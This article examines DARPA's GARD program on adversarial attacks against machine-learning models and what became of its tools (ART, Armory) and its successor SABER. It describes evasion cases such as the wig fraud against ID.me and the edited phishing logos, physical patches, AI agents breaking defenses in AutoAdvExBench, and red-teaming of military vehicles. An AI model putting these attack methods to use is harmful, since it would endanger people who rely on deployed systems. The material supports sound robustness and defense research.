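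The other half of the objection is that attackers often have an easier way. One man collected at least $3.4 million by getting past the identity checks of the company ID.me and filing at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driver's licenses, then wore the same wig in the selfie that ID.me compared with the license. MITRE classifies this as evading a model, but the failure was in accepting the forged licenses. The face comparison arguably gave the right answer, since both pictures showed the same man.

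In another case, criminals edited company logos on fake login pages by hand. The edits fooled the model for detecting imitated brands, but other parts of the same security product caught the pages. MITRE's entry cites a paper titled *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. An attacker can use a gradient to work out which way to change each pixel.

This objection is convincing for ordinary crime, and Draper half agreed with it when he told ZDNet that conventional cyberattacks were still easier. It is less convincing for war, because a hostile government can spend months on one important target and may be able to steal or capture the model it wants to fool. The lack of field evidence also does not show that military systems are safe. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who runs SABER, said in DARPA's announcement that there was no well-developed way to check deployed AI-enabled battlefield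 systems for such weaknesses.

### What he wasn't warning about

Draper's warning doesn't cover the misuse of systems that work as intended. In July 2025, for example, Ukrainian authorities reported a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which MITRE ATLAS attributes to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state. The program targeted Ukraine's security and defense sector and used a language model to write commands for the computers it infected. The model worked as its users intended, so better defenses against adversarial attacks would have made no difference.

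Draper saw value in AI too. When an Open Source Initiative host brought up science fiction about machines taking over, he replied that they "can also be wonderful partners," and said most of his work at DARPA was about making people more capable. He also worried about regulation so heavy that nobody could use AI, though he admitted he didn't know where to draw the line.

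## The defenses and shared tests he proposed, and what became of them

Draper wanted the people who build models and the people who test them to work from the same public collection of attacks. He told the Open Source Initiative that GARD was making tools for each group. Developers would harden a model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free library of attacks and defenses. A separate team, perhaps at a company that had bought the system, would then attack the model in Armory, a testbed from Two Six Technologies. ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and DARPA hoped to turn it into a definitive standard.

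Suppose a carmaker is considering a model that reads road signs. The developers train the model with a defense from ART and give it to the testers. The testers choose an Armory scenario, which sets the task and what the attacker can do, and put their settings in a configuration file. According to Two Six Technologies' *Welcome to Armory Testbed*, a single command naming that file starts an evaluation, so another laboratory can repeat the test by running the same file. Armory takes many of its attacks from ART.

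The testers need to measure both clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack. Draper said there was always a tradeoff between the two, and that nobody could make sensible policy without knowing how much a defense lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy.

### Adversarial training and its price

The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples. For each batch of training images, the computer finds an attack on the current model, then adjusts the model to give the right answers anyway. Mathematically, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training images, of the largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y). Here x is an image, y is its correct label, L measures the model's error, and δ is any change that alters no pixel by more than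 the limit ε. Because it searches for the worst δ at every step, adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image models, shows roughly how much defenses have improved. Its largest list uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. An undefended model classifies 94.78% of the clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The oldest adversarially trained model on the list, from 2018, scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under attack. The best one, from 2024, scores 93.68% and 73.71%.

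By that comparison, the best defense lowers accuracy by only about one point, which fits Draper's remark that developers give up "a little bit of accuracy." But the defended model is a much larger network than the undefended one, and its developers trained it on 300 million extra synthetic images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a fairer comparison by matching defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The average loss in accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four tests. About half of the matches were only approximate, and with exact matches alone the range was 4 to 14 points. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs in 1,000 categories, every match was exact and the average loss was 8.5 points. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on defenses rarely report the score of a comparable undefended model, so readers often can't tell how much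 accuracy the defense sacrificed.

### Two common mistakes in testing

When DARPA released the tools in 2021, it said methods for testing defenses were few and lacked rigor. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) describes the usual measures as simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security. Two of the GARD resources address specific mistakes.

A defense that passes tests on altered pixels may still fail against a printed sticker. APRICOT, short for Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, is a dataset for testing how well programs that locate objects in a scene resist physical patches. Different research groups can use the same patches and recreate an attack with 3D projection. Draper told DARPA that the purpose was to check that defenses were "actually solving the problems they are designed to address."

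Researchers also tend to test their own defense against a few known attacks and, if it holds, conclude that it works in general. Often a slightly different attack gets through. Google's researchers therefore contributed "test dummies", simple versions of common defense ideas that they already knew to be broken. People learning to evaluate defenses can examine these dummies to find out why they fail.

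In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) later asked AI agents to break 24 of the practice defenses, along with 51 defenses in the original, messier research code. In the paper's final version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the practice defenses but only 37% of those in research code. Google had rewritten the practice defenses to be easy to analyze, so a tester who has mastered them may still struggle with real code. Today's much stronger models would probably do better than those of 2025, which would make both thorough testing and attacks easier.

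### The case for doing it in the open

Draper's comparison with cryptography works well for defenses. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and it is much better for a rival researcher to find such weaknesses than for an enemy to find them.

Openness works less well for the models themselves. Cryptographers can publish a cipher because its security depends on a secret key, which a user can quickly replace. A model has no such key, and an attacker who obtains a copy can spend as long as they like preparing attacks. But Draper was asking people to share defenses and tests, which they can do without publishing the models they deploy.

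His other argument was that everyone buys software from everyone else. If American software is safe but Canadian software "has holes, what good is that when we put them all together?" he asked the Open Source Initiative. He also thought open societies do well when individuals have power, and he preferred a way of developing software that gave them that power.

A public library of attacks also helps attackers. Draper doesn't seem to have answered this worry directly. He came closest when he said that a whole community would look for a defense against each new attack, and everyone using ART could then download it. IBM Research answers more plainly that developers need state-of-the-art attacks to test their defenses. The US standards institute NIST (2025) is more worried about public tools for poisoning image data. People made these tools to help artists protect their copyright, but others could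 use them to do harm on a large scale.

Publishing the attacks in ART seems right, because Draper described them as the standard ones, and a capable attacker could find them in research papers anyway. But he was too optimistic about how fast defenses would spread. Adversarial training requires the developer to retrain, test and distribute the model, so a customer can't install it like a software patch. Meanwhile, the attack keeps working on every product that still has the old model.

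### Nothing like key length

In early 2022 Draper told Federal News Network that GARD's goal was "a theory that defends against all possible effects", by which he presumably meant attacks, including those nobody had thought of yet. Because this was a research goal, it doesn't strictly conflict with his later forecast that there would be no "silver bullet." By 2023, when GARD was close to its end, Draper admitted to the Open Source Initiative that the theory had a long way to go.

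He wanted a measure like the length of a cryptographic key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so someone trying every 128-bit key may need 2¹²⁸ attempts. Robust accuracy provides no such assurance because it measures only how a model did against the attacks someone tried.

The defense MeanSparse added a component to the best model on RobustBench and scored 75.28% against the standard attacks, which looked like a new record. When testers adapted the attack to the new component, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. Three other defenses, from 2019 and 2020, did much worse, scoring below 0.3%, which is practically the same as having no defense.

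The closest equivalent to key length is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer. RobustBench lists one model with such a proof, from 2020, and the proof covers 32.24% of the test images. The model classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly, so few people would want to use it. The proof doesn't cover stickers, which change a few pixels by far more than the limit.

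NIST is also pessimistic. It says fully robust systems may be mathematically impossible without extra assumptions, and calls the design of defenses an "inherently ad hoc and fallible process." New defenses often seem strong until someone tries an attack their designers didn't foresee. NIST also cites a proof that detecting altered examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, so detecting attacks and rejecting the input isn't an easy alternative.

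The record of 73.71% means that the best model gets more than a quarter of the attacked images wrong, including about 6% that it would get wrong without an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper that set the record, found that people also misread many of the images that had fooled the model. If an attack changes a picture of a cat so much that people no longer see a cat, the model hasn't made much of a mistake. The best achievable score is therefore below 100%, and the model is closer to it than the raw figure suggests.

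In April 2026, RobustBench's list had no entry newer than 2024, perhaps because researchers had turned to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that even the small problem of altered pixels remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they expect less progress on language models. In image tests, each image has a correct label and the rules limit how far the attacker can change it, so a computer can search for the worst case. Nobody can define a harmful chatbot answer that precisely, and the attacker can type anything. When *Position* was written, human experts were still finding better attacks than automated searches did.

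Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat. These problems limit Draper's remedy. Armory's approach suits models with a fixed task and a right answer, but not the chatbots and agents that now make up most newly recorded cases.

### Measure first, then regulate

The Open Source Initiative's hosts asked Draper about the AI rules that Europe and the United States were drafting. He said he wasn't well qualified to judge particular proposals, and talked about Armory instead. He said policymakers first needed a way to measure how vulnerable a system was in a particular use, and could then hold systems on which lives depend to a higher standard. He wanted "some extensive regulation" that would not cripple the industry. When the hosts pressed him to name a gap that regulators should fill, he said he wasn't sure.

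He also suggested involving insurers, who might have to pay if someone fooled a self-driving car. The idea is appealing because an insurer can charge more for a vulnerable system without waiting for a law. But insurers normally rely on past claims, and hardly any attacks are on record. They would have to use test scores instead, and they can't tell from a robust accuracy of, say, 60% how often people will attack a car or how many of the errors will end in a crash.

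Draper wanted to measure first and base rules on the results, which is sensible when good measurements are cheap. But companies may not make expensive measurements until somebody forces them to. NIST notes that in fields such as avionics and cryptography, people use costly mathematical verification mainly where regulations require it. So some rules may have to come before the measurements.

### After DARPA's money ran out

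The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the program was ending. DefenseScoop reported that by March 2024 DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which the Pentagon had set up two years earlier to speed up its use of AI. Matt Turek of DARPA called the office a natural partner because it could share the tools across the department and adapt them to military needs.

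Draper had also told Federal News Network that he wanted the military to vet the AI systems it acquired before putting them into service. A year after the handover, the military was still far from doing this. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, told prospective contractors that the department lacked adequate tools, a testing ground for the work, and proper guidelines for certifying the teams that would do it. Even allowing for his interest in promoting a new program, his account reflects poorly on what GARD had left behind in the military.

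Draper hoped that by 2024 an international community outside the Pentagon would be maintaining the tools, with IBM organizing the work on ART and Two Six the work on Armory. ART is still in use, though its development has slowed. Version 1.20.0 added support for newer object detection programs and another way to score robustness, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. In June 2026, the latest release listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* was a small update from July 2025. ART had about 27,700 downloads in the preceding 30 days, including automated ones. OpenTrain, which tracks research code, dates the last change to ART to December 2025.

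That latest release also has a security hole. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes how an attacker could plant a malicious model file so that ART runs the attacker's code when someone loads the file to test it. This is an ordinary software flaw in only one component, but it's embarrassing for a tool meant to examine models that may be untrustworthy.

Armory has done much worse. Two Six Technologies stopped developing the original version and pointed users to a successor, *armory-library*. According to the software catalog Ecosyste.ms, its last release was on June 26, 2024. That version was still current in May 2026, when depscope listed three downloads a week.

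The testers' half of Draper's plan mostly stopped when GARD ended, and Armory did not become the common standard he wanted. He had expected companies to lead the testing work, because academics tend not to do it. Some companies may be testing their models privately, and people who test language models have newer open-source tools, such as Garak and PyRIT, which NIST lists.

### Testing real vehicles

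SABER examines how well these attacks work outside the laboratory, a question that GARD left open. DARPA's *SABER* calls the risks to battlefield systems "largely unknown." DARPA plans to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone, in two nine-month exercises. It can combine physical tricks with hacking and electronic warfare, provided that the attack makes the AI fail. SABER covers only AI that recognizes and classifies things, so it excludes language models.

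Bastian proposes to score the red team with the formula R = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C). P is the share of normal performance that the vehicle keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 10 mph to 4, so that P is 0.4. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 2.1. If the team then halves the preparation time for the same attack, R rises to about 2.6, a gain of 22%. Bastian's target is a 20% gain from the first to the third of the four experiments in each exercise.

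This is closer to what Draper wanted than robust accuracy is, because it accounts for how much work the attacker has to do. But key length gives a rough idea of the work any attacker faces in trying every key, whereas R describes one team's effort, and a better team might need much less.

SABER was still in its early stages in the first half of 2026. In February, DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award that month, for $4.7 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company developing the physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. That contract should run until about spring 2028, so the full results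 are probably a long way off.

The public may never see most of them. Bastian's plan separates the participants with one barrier for classified information and another for controlled information, whereas Draper said all of GARD's research was public. The secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a working attack on a vehicle that soldiers rely on would be reckless. But it prevents outsiders from checking the work as cryptographers would, and the makers of civilian cars may learn little from it.
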